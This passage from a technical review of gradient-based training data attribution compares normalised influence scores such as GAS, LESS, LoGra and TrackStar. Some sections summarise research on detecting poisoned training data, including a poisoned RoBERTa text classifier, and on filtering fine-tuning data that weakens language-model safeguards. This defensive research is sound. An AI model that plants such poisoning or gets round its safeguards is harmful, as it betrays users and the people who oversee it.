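Gradient size can also vary widely between layers of the same network. In an experiment with poisoned images, the first and last layers had 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the test gradient's length. A cosine over the whole gradient mostly compares those two layers. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also tested GAS-L, a version that scales each layer's part of the gradient to length 1 separately.

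### Detection and removal

Hammoudeh and Lowd then tested both versions, GAS and GAS-L, on four published attacks, one on speech recognition, two on image classification and one on text classification. The text dataset had 50 poisoned sentences among more than 67,000, and the text classifier was RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters. Given a test example that the attack had targeted, they identified the poisoned speech and text almost perfectly and found most of the poisoned images.

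Normalisation also improved the scores that use only the final model. It generally increased the area under the precision–recall curve about tenfold, and in one case 600-fold, partly because the original scores were so poor. Searching for unusually long gradients instead would not have worked, because some clean speech recordings had longer gradients than any of the poisoned ones.

The user may not know which predictions an attacker has targeted. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore look for test examples with an unusual number of very high GAS scores. For each test example, they subtract the median from the training examples' scores and divide by a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot distort. They then compare test examples by how far the highest scores lie above the rest. For each suspicious test example, they remove the highest-scoring training examples and retrain, repeating until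 the model's prediction changes. The method has a setting for the expected number of high scores, and smaller poisoned groups are much harder to detect.

The researchers also removed high-scoring examples from clean data, which tests whether normalised scores identify real causes. They trained a network, pre-trained on eight CIFAR10 classes, to tell the other two apart. For each test image, they removed a percentage of the training data, starting with the highest scores, and retrained the network 20 times. At every percentage tested, removing examples by normalised score caused at least as many errors on that image as removing them by original score, averaged over five pairs of classes.

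This is stronger evidence than comparing how relevant the examples look, but it concerns groups of examples and borderline test images, which retrained models already misclassified 10% to 20% of the time. The researchers chose these images so that any change would be measurable. For influence functions, the advantage of normalising also narrowed as they removed more data. In Pezeshkpour and colleagues' similar experiment with sentence pairs, the unnormalised scores found the more important groups, so normalisation does not always help.

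### Text length and surprising tokens

A language model makes one prediction for each token (a word or part of a word) in a training text. The text's gradient combines the gradients of all these predictions, so the gradient's length depends on the number of tokens and on whether the loss is a sum or an average over them.

Suppose the token gradients are equally long and at right angles to one another. The length of the sum of $T$ gradients is then proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, and the length of their average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The gradient of a 4-token text is therefore 10 times as long as that of a 400-token text if the loss is averaged over tokens, but one tenth as long if the loss is summed.

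Real token gradients are not all perpendicular or equally long, but *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports the same tendency in instruction tuning, which trains a language model on pairs of instructions and responses. With the loss averaged over each response's tokens, longer responses had shorter gradients, so the gradient dot product heavily favoured short responses.

A few surprising tokens can also dominate a text's gradient. Suppose the model gives 99 tokens in a text a probability of 0.99 and one token a probability of 0.01, and that the error is 99 times as long for the unlikely token, as in the earlier two-class example. If the token gradients are perpendicular and their lengths differ only because of the error, the unlikely token accounts for about 99% of the squared length of the text's gradient. That token might be a typing error or a rare name that has little to do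 with the rest of the text.

The gradient cosine corrects for text length but not for a surprising token that dominates the combined gradient. Scaling the combined gradient to length 1 doesn't change its direction, so it still points in almost the same direction as that token's gradient. Scaling each token's gradient before combining them would prevent this, but it would require a separate gradient for every token. Xia and colleagues think token-level scores would take too much computation and acknowledge that averaging may work less well for long texts.

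### LESS and the choice of fine-tuning data

LESS selects examples for instruction tuning. The user supplies a handful of examples of a task, and the method searches a large dataset for training examples that should lower the loss on them. The score is

$$\text{LESS}(i, test) = \sum_t \bar\eta_t \, \cos(g_{test}^{(t)}, \, \Gamma_i^{(t)})$$

where $\bar\eta_t$ is the average step size in one pass through the data. The vector $\Gamma_i$ replaces the training gradient because language models usually learn with an optimiser called Adam, which does not simply step against the gradient. Adam keeps one running average of past gradients and another of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. $\Gamma_i$ is the update that Adam would make after seeing example $i$.

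The cosine removes the length of this update, but the length of $g_i$ still affects its direction. The numerator of $\Gamma_i$ is

$$\beta_1 m + (1 - \beta_1) g_i$$

apart from a constant, where $m$ is the running average of earlier gradients and is the same for every candidate. With the usual setting of $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $m$ has nine times the weight of the new gradient. If $g_i$ is short, as it tends to be for long responses, $\Gamma_i$ points mostly in the direction set by $m$. LESS scores for long responses may therefore differ less from one another than their gradients do.

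To compute the scores, Xia and colleagues first train a small set of additional parameters, called a LoRA adapter, on a random 5% of the data and save four checkpoints. They compress each example's gradient or update to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which approximately preserves angles. If the target task has several subtasks, each training example gets its highest score across them. Xia and colleagues then train the final model on the 5% of examples with the highest scores.

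Their dataset contained about 270,000 examples, and they tested the result on three benchmarks: exam questions (MMLU), questions about passages in nine languages (TydiQA) and difficult reasoning problems (BBH). The scores for Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, were:

| Fine-tuning data | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| Top 5% by shared words (BM25) | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
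| Top 5% by internal representations | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| Top 5% by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| All data | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

LESS was the best way to choose 5% of the data, although training on all of it was better on two of the three benchmarks. Xia and colleagues report markedly worse results when they used the dot product instead of the cosine. Normalisation therefore improves the selected data in this setting, as well as making the list look more relevant.

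Gradients can find examples of the same task that word matching misses. For a Bengali question about a passage, BM25, which matches words, and a comparison of internal representations both returned Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, such as hate-speech detection. LESS, which uses gradients, returned an English question about a passage.

The advantage over internal representations may not hold in general. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which a method based on internal activations outperformed influence-based selection at larger scales. LESS remains in use, however, and *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) includes LESS scores among its similarity measures for choosing data.

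### LoGra and self-influence

Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) kept the curvature matrix in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*. They wanted to trace a language model's output to its training texts, partly so that the people who supplied the data could be credited or paid. Their method, LoGra, compresses each layer's gradient with two small projection matrices and stores the result, so that later queries do not have to recompute the training gradients.

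They report that ordinary influence functions frequently ranked outliers with long gradients as the most valuable texts. They therefore switched to ell-RelatIF for their language models. It normalises by self-influence, which cancels the gradient's length, whether that length comes from a surprising text or from the number of tokens.

Choe and colleagues searched a billion tokens of web text for the sources of three models' outputs. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and GPT-2 XL, the highest-ranked texts mostly resembled the output in meaning, style or vocabulary. For example, when Llama 3 answered a question about a product for manipulating dreams, the top text was a scientific article about inducing lucid dreams.

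Even with normalisation, some of the highest-ranked texts had no visible connection to the output, especially for Pythia-1.4B, the smallest of the three models. Choe and colleagues suggest that the output may be too incoherent for its gradient to carry useful information, that the billion tokens may contain nothing relevant, or that the gradients may reflect features people cannot recognise. The last explanation is hard to reject by reading the texts, since any text that seems irrelevant would fit it. Retraining without the texts would test it, but the researchers retrained only much smaller models. They introduced RelatIF for the larger ones, so the retraining results are not evidence that it makes the scores more accurate.

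### What newer work uses

Work from 2026 mostly leaves out the curvature matrix. Kachler and colleagues trained a small text encoder to reproduce the gradient cosines of a larger language model, because the encoder is much faster to run. They chose the cosine to avoid giving too much weight to examples with long gradients, and left out the curvature matrix because estimates of it can be unstable.

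Kachler and colleagues used Pythia-1B to look for 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000 conversations. LESS had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.66, compared with 0.29 for BM25 and 0.54 for an ordinary text encoder. DataInf, which approximates the influence function, including its curvature matrix, reached only 0.15. The two gradient methods, LESS and DataInf, were almost equally good at finding training examples that stated a particular fact, with 50% and 47% of the relevant examples in their respective top 50s. They differ in their use of curvature and the optimiser as well as in normalisation, so we can't tell from the toxicity result which of these made the difference.

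In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used gradient scores to find fine-tuning examples that make language models less safe. They simplified LoRIF by removing its curvature correction and using only the last four blocks of the network. Scoring 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight graphics processors. They then removed the 20% of examples most similar to unsafe responses and trained several models on the rest. An automated attack on the models' safeguards succeeded up to 22% less often.

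Reddy and colleagues argue that they do not need the curvature correction because they use the scores only to rank examples. But curvature can also change the ranking, as it did in Koh and Liang's experiment with handwritten 1s and 7s. The success of the filtering supports using the simpler score to filter data, but does not show that rankings in general can do without the correction.

Their scoring formula is also an inner product, without division by gradient length. They scaled gradients to length 1 only when they compared settings that needed less compute on mathematics problems. Without that scaling, examples with long gradients have an advantage in the search for unsafe data, and they may make up more of the removed 20% than they would if scores depended only on gradient direction.

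In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets each. For 1,000 documents per model and dataset, they directly compared raw gradients, gradients scaled to length 1, gradients adjusted as in Adam, and influence functions with a curvature matrix. They measured how strongly the full rankings correlated and how well one score predicted which of two training examples another score would rank higher.

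The predictions were mostly good, but the correlations between full rankings were weaker, and those between influence functions and the other gradient scores were negligible. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree about pairs of examples even when their full rankings differ, which would make a score that needs little compute a useful substitute for one that needs a lot.

A simpler explanation is that two scores probably agree for some test examples and rank the data in nearly opposite orders for others. Kendall's correlation, one of the measures they used for full rankings, is based on the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order. Their prediction test fits a separate weight for each test example, and a negative weight reverses the order, so an accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5. Predictions can therefore be accurate while the average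 correlation is near zero, but a score that sometimes reverses the ranking would not be much use as a substitute.

Rankings from raw and unit-length gradients agree partly because dividing by a length cannot change a score's sign, so both rank every helpful example above every harmful one. The two full rankings can therefore agree quite well even when their top ten examples, where long gradients matter most, are completely different. Schoenegger and Roth did not aim to find which gradient works best, and their comparison does not settle whether normalisation improves a ranking.

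### Noise levels in diffusion models

In diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, a long gradient may have little to do with the training image. During training, the model receives an image with a randomly chosen amount of added noise and learns to predict that noise. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* that the gradient's length depends strongly on this amount, known as the timestep. In a model trained on 10,000 paintings and prints, gradients tended to be longest at the noisier timesteps.

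When Xie and colleagues applied TracIn to this model, an image could therefore rank highly for many unrelated outputs just because training happened to use it at a timestep with long gradients. To measure the effect, they took 500 images with scores near zero and recalculated each score at the timestep where that image's gradient was longest. The images moved an average of 4,287 places in a ranking of 10,000 by absolute score.

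Their corrected score, Diffusion-ReTrac, scales the training gradient to length 1 at its own timestep. It does the same to the test image's gradient at each of several timesteps before averaging them. At one checkpoint, the score is

$$\left( \text{average over } s \text{ of } \frac{g_{test}^{(s)}}{\|g_{test}^{(s)}\|} \right)^T \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}$$

where $s$ runs over the timesteps and random draws of noise for the test image. The full score adds these values over the checkpoints, weighted by step size. Scaling before averaging matters, because otherwise the timesteps with the longest gradients would determine the direction of the average.

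The researchers counted the different training images in the top ten lists for 16 test images. The share of distinct images rose from 31% with the uncorrected score to 96% with the corrected score on a dataset of celebrity faces, and from 29% to 81% on the paintings and prints. As with RelatIF, these increases do not show that the new images are relevant.

Another experiment provides better evidence of relevance. Xie and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 5,000 photographs of airplanes and 200 handwritten zeros, then looked for the training images that most influenced each output. For generated airplanes, the uncorrected score often ranked zeros at the top and did worse than random selection. ReTrac returned training images of the same kind as the output for both airplanes and zeros.

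In Hammoudeh and Lowd's classifiers, handwritten zeros were easy to learn, had short gradients and ranked too low even as influences on other zeros, whereas in the diffusion model they had long gradients and ranked too high as influences on airplanes. Normalisation helped in both cases because gradient length was a poor guide to relevance.

ReTrac's self-influence scores still identified the zeros as outliers, with all 200 among the 300 highest-scoring images, as they were without normalisation. These scores vary between images because ReTrac compares the gradient at one training timestep with an average over several. With an ordinary gradient cosine, every example's self-influence would be 1, so the scores could not distinguish outliers.

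Dividing the whole gradient by one length also does not address how much each part of the network should count. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) found that gradients from some parts of an image generator predicted the effects of changing its training data much better than gradients from other parts. They learn a separate weight for each group of parameters, whereas GAS-L gives every layer's gradient the same length. They note that TrackStar, a method for language models, combines normalisation with a curvature approximation but does not learn such weights.

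Their training procedure treats the highest-ranked examples from an existing score as correct, and adjusts the weights to raise those examples' scores relative to the overall size of all the scores. They report more accurate results for image classifiers, language models and diffusion models. However, if a few outliers dominate the original ranking, the procedure could learn weights that favour them even more, so it is safer to apply it to a score that already corrects for gradient length.

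### Comparison of the methods

The table lists the main scores and their corrections. For scores that use several checkpoints, the numerator and denominator apply at each checkpoint.

| Method | Numerator | Denominator | Curvature matrix | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | $g_{test}^T H^{-1} g_i$ | None | Yes | Estimate the effect of removing an example |
| theta-RelatIF | $g_{test}^T H^{-1} g_i$ | Length of $H^{-1} g_i$ | Yes | Explain one prediction |
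| ell-RelatIF | $g_{test}^T H^{-1} g_i$ | Square root of self-influence | Yes | Explain one prediction |
| Gradient cosine | $g_{test}^T g_i$ | Lengths of both gradients | No | Find similar or relevant examples |
| Renormalised influence function | $g_{test}^T H^{-1} g_i$ | Length of $g_i$ | Yes | Find poisoned or influential groups |
| GAS | $g_{test}^T g_i$ | Lengths of both gradients | No | Find poisoned data and its targets |
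| GAS-L | $g_{test}^T g_i$, layer by layer | Lengths of both gradients in each layer | No | Find poisoned data and its targets |
| LESS | $g_{test}^T \Gamma_i$ | Lengths of the test gradient and the Adam update | No, but Adam rescales each parameter | Select fine-tuning data |
| LoGra with ell-RelatIF | $g_{test}^T H^{-1} g_i$ on compressed gradients | Square root of self-influence | Yes | Trace language-model outputs |
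| Simplified LoRIF | $g_{test}^T g_i$ on compressed gradients | None in the scoring formula | No | Filter out unsafe fine-tuning data |
| Diffusion-ReTrac | $g_{test}^T g_i$, averaged over timesteps | Lengths of both gradients at each timestep | No | Trace generated images |

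## Why do some examples keep recurring after normalisation?

A training example can rank highly for many unrelated predictions because of its gradient's direction as well as its length. If most test gradients share a common direction, a training gradient that points the same way has a fairly high cosine similarity with all of them, and dividing by the gradient norm doesn't change that similarity.

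### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model has two parameters, and two unrelated test examples have the gradients (4, 3) and (4, −3). Their common direction is the first axis. Training example A has a short gradient along that axis, (1, 0). Training examples B and C have longer gradients, (0, 5) and (0, −5), and each helps one test example and harms the other.

| Training example | Dot product, test 1 | Dot product, test 2 | Cosine, test 1 | Cosine, test 2 |
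|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 15 | −15 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| C | −15 | 15 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

The gradient dot product ranks B first for test 1 and C first for test 2, but the gradient cosine ranks A first for both. Normalisation creates the repetition here, because A's short gradient keeps it out of first place under the dot product.

The same thing happens with any number of test examples. Divide each of $T$ test gradients $g_t$ by its length and call the average of the results $d$. The average cosine of training example $i$ over the test set is then

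$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_t \cos(g_t, g_i) = \frac{d^T g_i}{\|g_i\|} = \|d\| \, \cos(g_i, d)$$

The length of $d$ is 0 if the test gradients have no common direction and 1 if they all point the same way. The longer $d$ is, the more a training example's influence scores rise across the test examples when its gradient points along $d$.

Nearest-neighbour search has a similar problem, known as hubness, in which a few items are the nearest neighbours of many others. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) attributes it to items close to the mean of the data, which tend to be near everything else.

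### Global, group and specific influence in music models

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, measured how much of an influence score is common to all of a model's outputs. They wanted to know whether such scores could be used to set payments to musicians whose recordings were used to train a music generator. If the same few recordings rank highly for almost every output, their owners would receive part of almost every payment.

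The researchers fine-tuned two sizes each of two music generators, MusicGen and InspireMusic, on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks. Each model then generated 480 clips, five for each of 96 text prompts in 12 genres. The researchers scored each segment's influence on each clip with six methods and three variants.

They first standardised the scores for each clip to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then split the score of segment $i$ for clip $t$ into three parts:

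$$z_{it} = z_i^{\text{global}} + z_{i,c(t)}^{\text{group}} + z_{it}^{\text{specific}}$$

The global part is the segment's average score over all 480 clips. After subtracting it, Han and colleagues used k-means clustering to sort the clips into 12 groups with similar remaining scores. The group part is the segment's average remaining score over $c(t)$, the group containing clip $t$, and the specific part is whatever is left.

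The share of each part is its sum of squares divided by the sum of squares of all the scores. Because the scores are standardised, the global share also equals the average correlation between the scores for two clips, if each clip's pairing with itself counts too. Unrelated scores would give a share of 1/480, or about 0.002. The global shares were:

| Method | MusicGen, small | MusicGen, large | InspireMusic, base | InspireMusic, 1.5B |
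|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.106 | 0.131 | 0.360 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.106 | 0.128 | 0.359 | 0.401 |
| TracIn | 0.135 | 0.139 | 0.454 | 0.651 |
| LoGra | 0.059 | 0.070 | 0.132 | 0.134 |
| TRAK, weakest curvature weighting | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.042 | 0.036 |
| TRAK, strongest curvature weighting | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.022 |

Normalising by length lowered the global share by at most 0.003. Scores that use a curvature matrix, such as LoGra and TRAK, had much smaller global shares, though still well above chance. Across all TRAK variants, including one that averages over three fine-tuned models, the share ranged from 0.014 to 0.043.

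The group shares are harder to interpret because k-means chooses the groups to fit the scores. Even if the scores were noise, this would raise the share above the 0.02 or so found for randomly assigned groups. The share ranged from 0.113 to 0.212 for the gradient dot product, but only from 0.028 to 0.052 for TRAK, so the fitting could account for much of the difference between TRAK and random groups. The groups also had little to do with genre. With the gradient dot product, two clips in the same group shared a genre about 10% of the time, against 8% by chance.

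### Length or direction?

To find out where the global part comes from, Han and colleagues compared each segment's global score with its gradient norm and with its cosine to the common direction $d$. For both the gradient dot product and the gradient cosine, the global score's rank correlation was between −0.06 and 0.15 with the norm and at least 0.99 with the cosine to $d$. The length of $d$ was between 0.19 and 0.29, compared with about 0.05 expected from 480 random directions.

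The gradient cosine's correlation with the common direction is weak evidence because it follows almost entirely from the formula above. Han and colleagues also warn that it largely follows from the definitions of both scores. LoGra and TRAK provide better evidence because they do not use the raw test gradient directly. Their global scores still had correlations of 0.29 to 0.71 with the common direction, and at most 0.18 with the gradient norm.

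The weak correlation between gradient norm and global score doesn't rule out an effect of the norm either. If examples with large gradient norms had very high and very low scores equally often, they would fill both ends of the ranking, but the correlation would be near zero.

The close agreement between the dot product and the cosine is more convincing. The global score from the dot product is roughly the segment's gradient norm times its alignment with the common direction. Widely varying norms would have changed the ranking, but the dot product still ranked the segments almost exactly by alignment, so the norms probably varied little in this experiment.

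We would expect this because all the segments lasted ten seconds and had the same number of audio tokens, so differences in duration could not affect the length of their gradients. The music also had no class labels, so wrong labels could not lengthen any gradients. The study shows that a shared gradient direction is enough to make examples recur when gradient lengths are similar, but length may still matter in data with outliers or wrong labels.

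The four models are also alike in that they all generate music token by token and were fine-tuned on the same recordings. The study did not test RelatIF. Because RelatIF combines curvature with normalisation, its global share might be closer to LoGra's than to the gradient cosine's.

### Do the recurring examples affect every output?

A high global score could still be an error of the method. Han and colleagues checked this by deleting the 3,000 segments (10% of the data) with the highest global scores and fine-tuning the original model again. They compared this model with one trained without 3,000 random segments, measuring the average log-likelihood per token that each gave to the generated clips. They repeated the test for each of the 12 groups and for 12 randomly chosen prompts, ranking segments by the group and specific parts.

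The changes in log-likelihood, in thousandths, for segments chosen by the gradient dot product were:

| Part used to choose segments | MusicGen, small | MusicGen, large | InspireMusic, base | InspireMusic, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | −1.79 | −0.88 | −14.86 | −11.66 |
| Group | −1.15 | −0.68 | −6.14 | −7.46 |
| Specific | −5.89 | −2.81 | −22.24 | −9.83 |

The global row gives the average fall in likelihood over all clips, relative to random deletion. The group row shows how much further likelihood fell for the targeted group than for the other groups, and the specific row compares a prompt's clips with others in the same group. All the values are negative, so each part predicted a real effect of the expected kind, but the effects were small. Deleting a tenth of the data by global score lowered the probability of a typical token by 0.1% to 1.5%.

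The researchers repeated the deletions with TRAK, and the falls were larger in all twelve comparisons. TRAK's global share was far smaller than the dot product's, but the segments it ranked highest globally affected the model's outputs more. A large global share therefore doesn't mean a method is good at finding examples with a large global effect. Leaving out the curvature matrix may explain some of what the dot product's scores have in common.

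Examples can also recur when researchers measure influence without gradients. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) measures influence by training a finished model further, and uses this as its standard. For film-review sentences, the same two training sentences were the most influential for almost all the test sentences, although the comparison covered only a subset of the training data.

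### Subtracting the average score

The simplest correction for a common direction is to subtract each training example's average score over a set of test examples. For the gradient dot product, this is the same as subtracting the average test gradient $\bar g$ from the gradient of each test example:

$$g_t^T g_i - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{s} g_s^T g_i = (g_t - \bar g)^T g_i$$

In the two-dimensional example, A's scores fall to 0 for both test examples, while B's and C's do not change. B then ranks first for test 1 and C for test 2, whether we use the dot product or the cosine.

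Normalisation is still needed with subtraction. A training example whose long gradient points away from the common direction can have scores that swing between large positive and large negative values but average near zero, so subtracting the average barely changes them. Subtraction also needs a set of test examples to average over. With only one, every score becomes zero, and with a narrow set, subtraction removes whatever those examples have in common, which may be what the user wants to study.

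Han and colleagues compute specific scores by also subtracting a group average, so the results depend on how the groups are defined. When they grouped the clips by genre instead of by k-means, about half of the 50 highest-ranked segments changed for the dot product, the cosine and TracIn, and 20% to 36% changed for the other methods. Their deletion test shows that specific scores identify segments with a particular effect on one prompt. However, Han and colleagues did not compare this with deleting segments by the original scores, so we can't tell how much the subtraction helped.

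Some evidence comes from vectors other than gradients. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped a small language model's internal activations into clusters and found that subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002. This confirms that subtraction removes a common direction, but not that it improves a ranking. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that rescaling the similarities works better against hubs than centring the data in searches across different media, such as finding a picture from a description. Whether this holds for gradients is an open question.

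### Weighting by curvature

Multiplying by the inverse of a curvature matrix shrinks common gradient directions without removing them. A direction that many long gradients share has a large entry in the Fisher matrix, so the inverse shrinks it. This probably explains why LoGra and TRAK had smaller global shares in the music models. TRAK's damping constant controls the strength of this effect. Reducing it from 1 to 0.01 lowered the global share for the small MusicGen model from 0.032 to 0.019.

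We can try this in the two-dimensional example by building the matrix from the two test gradients. Their average outer product is $\text{diag}(16, 9)$, and multiplying each gradient by the inverse square root of this matrix turns the test gradients into (1, 1) and (1, −1). A's cosine with each is then 0.71, equal to B's cosine with test 1 and C's with test 2. A no longer ranks first alone, but it still ties for first on both tests.

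Ell-RelatIF would do this with the same matrix. Theta-RelatIF would still rank A first for both, because $H^{-1}$ changes the lengths of these three training gradients but not their directions. The two versions of RelatIF can therefore differ in how well they handle a common direction.

However, curvature matrices normally come from training data. If the test examples share a feature that is rare in that data, such as the wording of a question, the matrix may hardly shrink the corresponding gradient direction.

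### TrackStar

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced facts to their sources using prompts with fixed templates, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". Passages resembling the template kept ranking highly for different facts, even with normalised gradients and a curvature matrix.

Their method, TrackStar, adds the test prompts to the matrix:

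$$R = \lambda R_{\text{eval}} + (1 - \lambda) R_{\text{train}}$$

The method first divides each parameter's gradient by its typical size during training, then compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. The score is the cosine between $R^{-1/2} g_{test}$ and $R^{-1/2} g_i$. $R_{\text{train}}$ comes from training gradients and $R_{\text{eval}}$ from the gradients of the test prompts.

Chang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that the matrix would shrink roughly the 1,000 strongest directions in the prompts' gradients. Using $R_{\text{eval}}$ alone would greatly magnify directions that are rare among the prompts, and $R_{\text{eval}}$ may have no inverse when there are few prompts.

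Chang and colleagues describe scaling to unit length as equivalent to ell-RelatIF. But the mixed matrix changes what counts as global influence. It extends the limit on loss changes to the other prompts in the task as well as the training inputs, so an example that helps every prompt equally receives a larger penalty.

They tested each correction separately on a language model with 8 billion parameters and 5,415 facts, searching 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia. They measured how often the top ten included a sentence that states the fact. They also took one further training step on each of the top ten sentences and recorded the average rise in the probability of the correct answer. The results were:

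| Ranking | Fact in top ten | Rise in probability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.358 | 0.65 |
| Cosine with both parameter scaling and training curvature | 0.406 | 0.87 |
| TrackStar | 0.496 | 0.90 |
| Shared words (BM25) | 0.773 | 0.41 |

Normalising to unit length accounts for most of the improvement. The last step to TrackStar changes only the matrix, so it isolates the effect of correcting for the common direction. With that correction, the method retrieved considerably more sentences that state the fact, but their effect on the model hardly increased.

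The importance of unit length was even clearer in a search of all 365 million passages of the model's web training data. A sentence or passage stating the fact appeared in the top ten for 1.5% of facts without unit length, 39.3% with it, and 51.5% for TrackStar. All three used the scaling by parameter. The dot product often returned long, irrelevant passages. TrackStar adds up the loss over all the tokens in a passage, and some passages had 2,048 tokens. This is probably why normalisation mattered so much here and so little for music segments of equal length.

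In Barshan and colleagues' retraining test, RelatIF's top examples had a slightly smaller effect on the test example than the influence function's. In Chang and colleagues' test, each correction increased the effect on the answer, even though the test placed no limit on other changes to the model. Chang and colleagues conclude that the corrections remove noise from the scores. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Chang and colleagues used a single training step, which is different from deleting an example and retraining.

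TrackStar still returns some irrelevant passages. When the model answered "English" to a question about the language of "Présent", one of the top three passages was a web page that repeated a notice about which languages an entry was available in. Chang and colleagues suspect that many slightly relevant statements can add up to a high score when their gradients are combined into one for the whole passage.

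The method also needs a set of prompts that share whatever the user wants to ignore. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is partly subjective. Someone investigating how the model learned to follow the template would want the passages that TrackStar suppresses.

### Form and content

A template is one case of a wider problem. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, asked whether two examples have similar gradients because they involve the same task or because their answers have the same form. Task and answer form usually go together. Tests of factual knowledge, for instance, are often multiple-choice.

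To separate them, the researchers rewrote five sets of questions (trivia, reading, school mathematics, science and computer code) in seven answer formats. The formats were of three kinds: true-or-false or yes-or-no, multiple choice with four options, and JSON, a structured data format. The researchers then compared the gradients of the answers, using 64 examples from each of the 35 combinations of question set and format.

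Some datasets have noisier gradients than others, so Kim and colleagues divided the average cosine between datasets $A$ and $B$ by $\sqrt{c_A c_B}$, where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average cosines within each dataset. The adjusted cosine was near 0.4 for different tasks with the same class of answer, and near 0 for the same task with different classes. The pattern held in eight models from four families and at every training stage examined. But the cosines between individual examples, which determine rankings, are smaller than the adjusted cosines.

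The result makes sense because the gradients cover only the answer. If the answer is a single letter, much of the gradient may concern how to choose and write a letter. Kim and colleagues left out the parameters that represent individual words, so shared vocabulary can't directly explain the similarity.

Kim and colleagues also examined the fine-tuning data that LESS had selected for Xia and colleagues' three benchmarks. Each selection over-represented the benchmark's own answer format. Relative to the full dataset, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for MMLU, step-by-step reasoning was 2.4 times as common for BBH, and short answers were 1.9 times as common for TydiQA. Single-letter answers were still only about 3% of the MMLU selection, because they made up only 0.9% of the full dataset.

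These findings cast doubt on Xia and colleagues' view that gradients identify reasoning skills beyond surface form, but not on the measured gains from LESS, because training on the right answer format can itself improve benchmark results. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this. Their experiment covers only English question answering, and JSON was the only format in its class.

Answer format produces what the music study calls group influence. If all of a user's test examples have the same format, the format becomes a common direction. Subtracting the average score or adding the test examples to the curvature matrix should then reduce its influence. Kim and colleagues measured plain cosines and did not try either correction.

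*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tests what happens when form and content conflict. The researchers taught a language model invented functions, each with one fixed output, then asked questions in a format that none of the explanatory documents used. When they added documents in that format about irrelevant functions, TRAK found almost none of the relevant documents, and EK-FAC, an influence function, found fewer than before. Even without these distractors, the gradient cosine, LoGra and TrackStar each found fewer than 35% of the relevant documents.

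The researchers trace much of the failure to individual tokens. A model that has learned a fact assigns a probability $p$ close to 1 to the tokens that express it. The gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1 - p$, so these tokens contribute almost nothing to the document's gradient. This is Hammoudeh and Lowd's low-loss penalty at the level of single tokens, and dividing the whole gradient by its norm cannot correct it.

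They therefore removed the factor from each token's gradient and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. With these changes, the gradient dot product found 100% of the right documents in one setting with distractors, up from 1%. Averaged over all settings, the gains ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the dot product.

The invented functions make this an unusually clean test, but removing the factor also helped on real facts. The researchers deleted the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on those facts fell by 40% when the factor was removed from TRAK's score, compared with 8% for the standard score. For the dot product and EK-FAC, averaging only the top ten token scores made little further difference, changing the fall by at most six points in either direction.

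## When should outliers stay at the top of the ranking?

Outliers should stay at the top when the question is about the training data or the model as a whole. To find wrong labels, or to predict what deleting an example would change, we need the gradient length that normalisation removes. An outlier can also be the real cause of a single bad prediction.

### Finding wrong labels

Self-influence measures each training example's effect on its own loss, so it can rank a training set without any test data. Koh and Liang tested this ranking on 4,147 emails labelled as spam or not spam. They flipped a random 10% of the labels, trained a logistic regression on the words in the emails, and simulated a person who works down the ranking and corrects any flipped label. They repeated this 40 times with different flipped labels. For the same number of emails checked, going in order of self-influence found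 more flipped labels than going in order of loss or at random, and the repaired data gave a model that was more accurate on new emails.

Ranking by self-influence also finds wrong labels in a neural network. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of about 6,000 MNIST images and trained a network with two hidden layers. They computed self-influence with the PBRF, the procedure that influence functions approximate. Checking the top 20% of the ranking found over 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions gave similar results. They compared both methods only with random checking, which would find about 20%.

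Influence functions did not predict the effect of retraining for this kind of network, so a score that is good at finding wrong labels can still predict poorly how deleting an example would change the model.

Randomly assigned labels are probably easier to spot than real mistakes. Zhu and Cangelosi also ranked the original MNIST images by self-influence, without adding any errors, and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous. Some images labelled 3 looked more like an 8, and some labelled 7 looked more like a 4 or a 9. They argue that self-influence has a better theoretical basis than loss for finding such images, but they report no comparison of the two.

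### How much does self-influence add to the loss?

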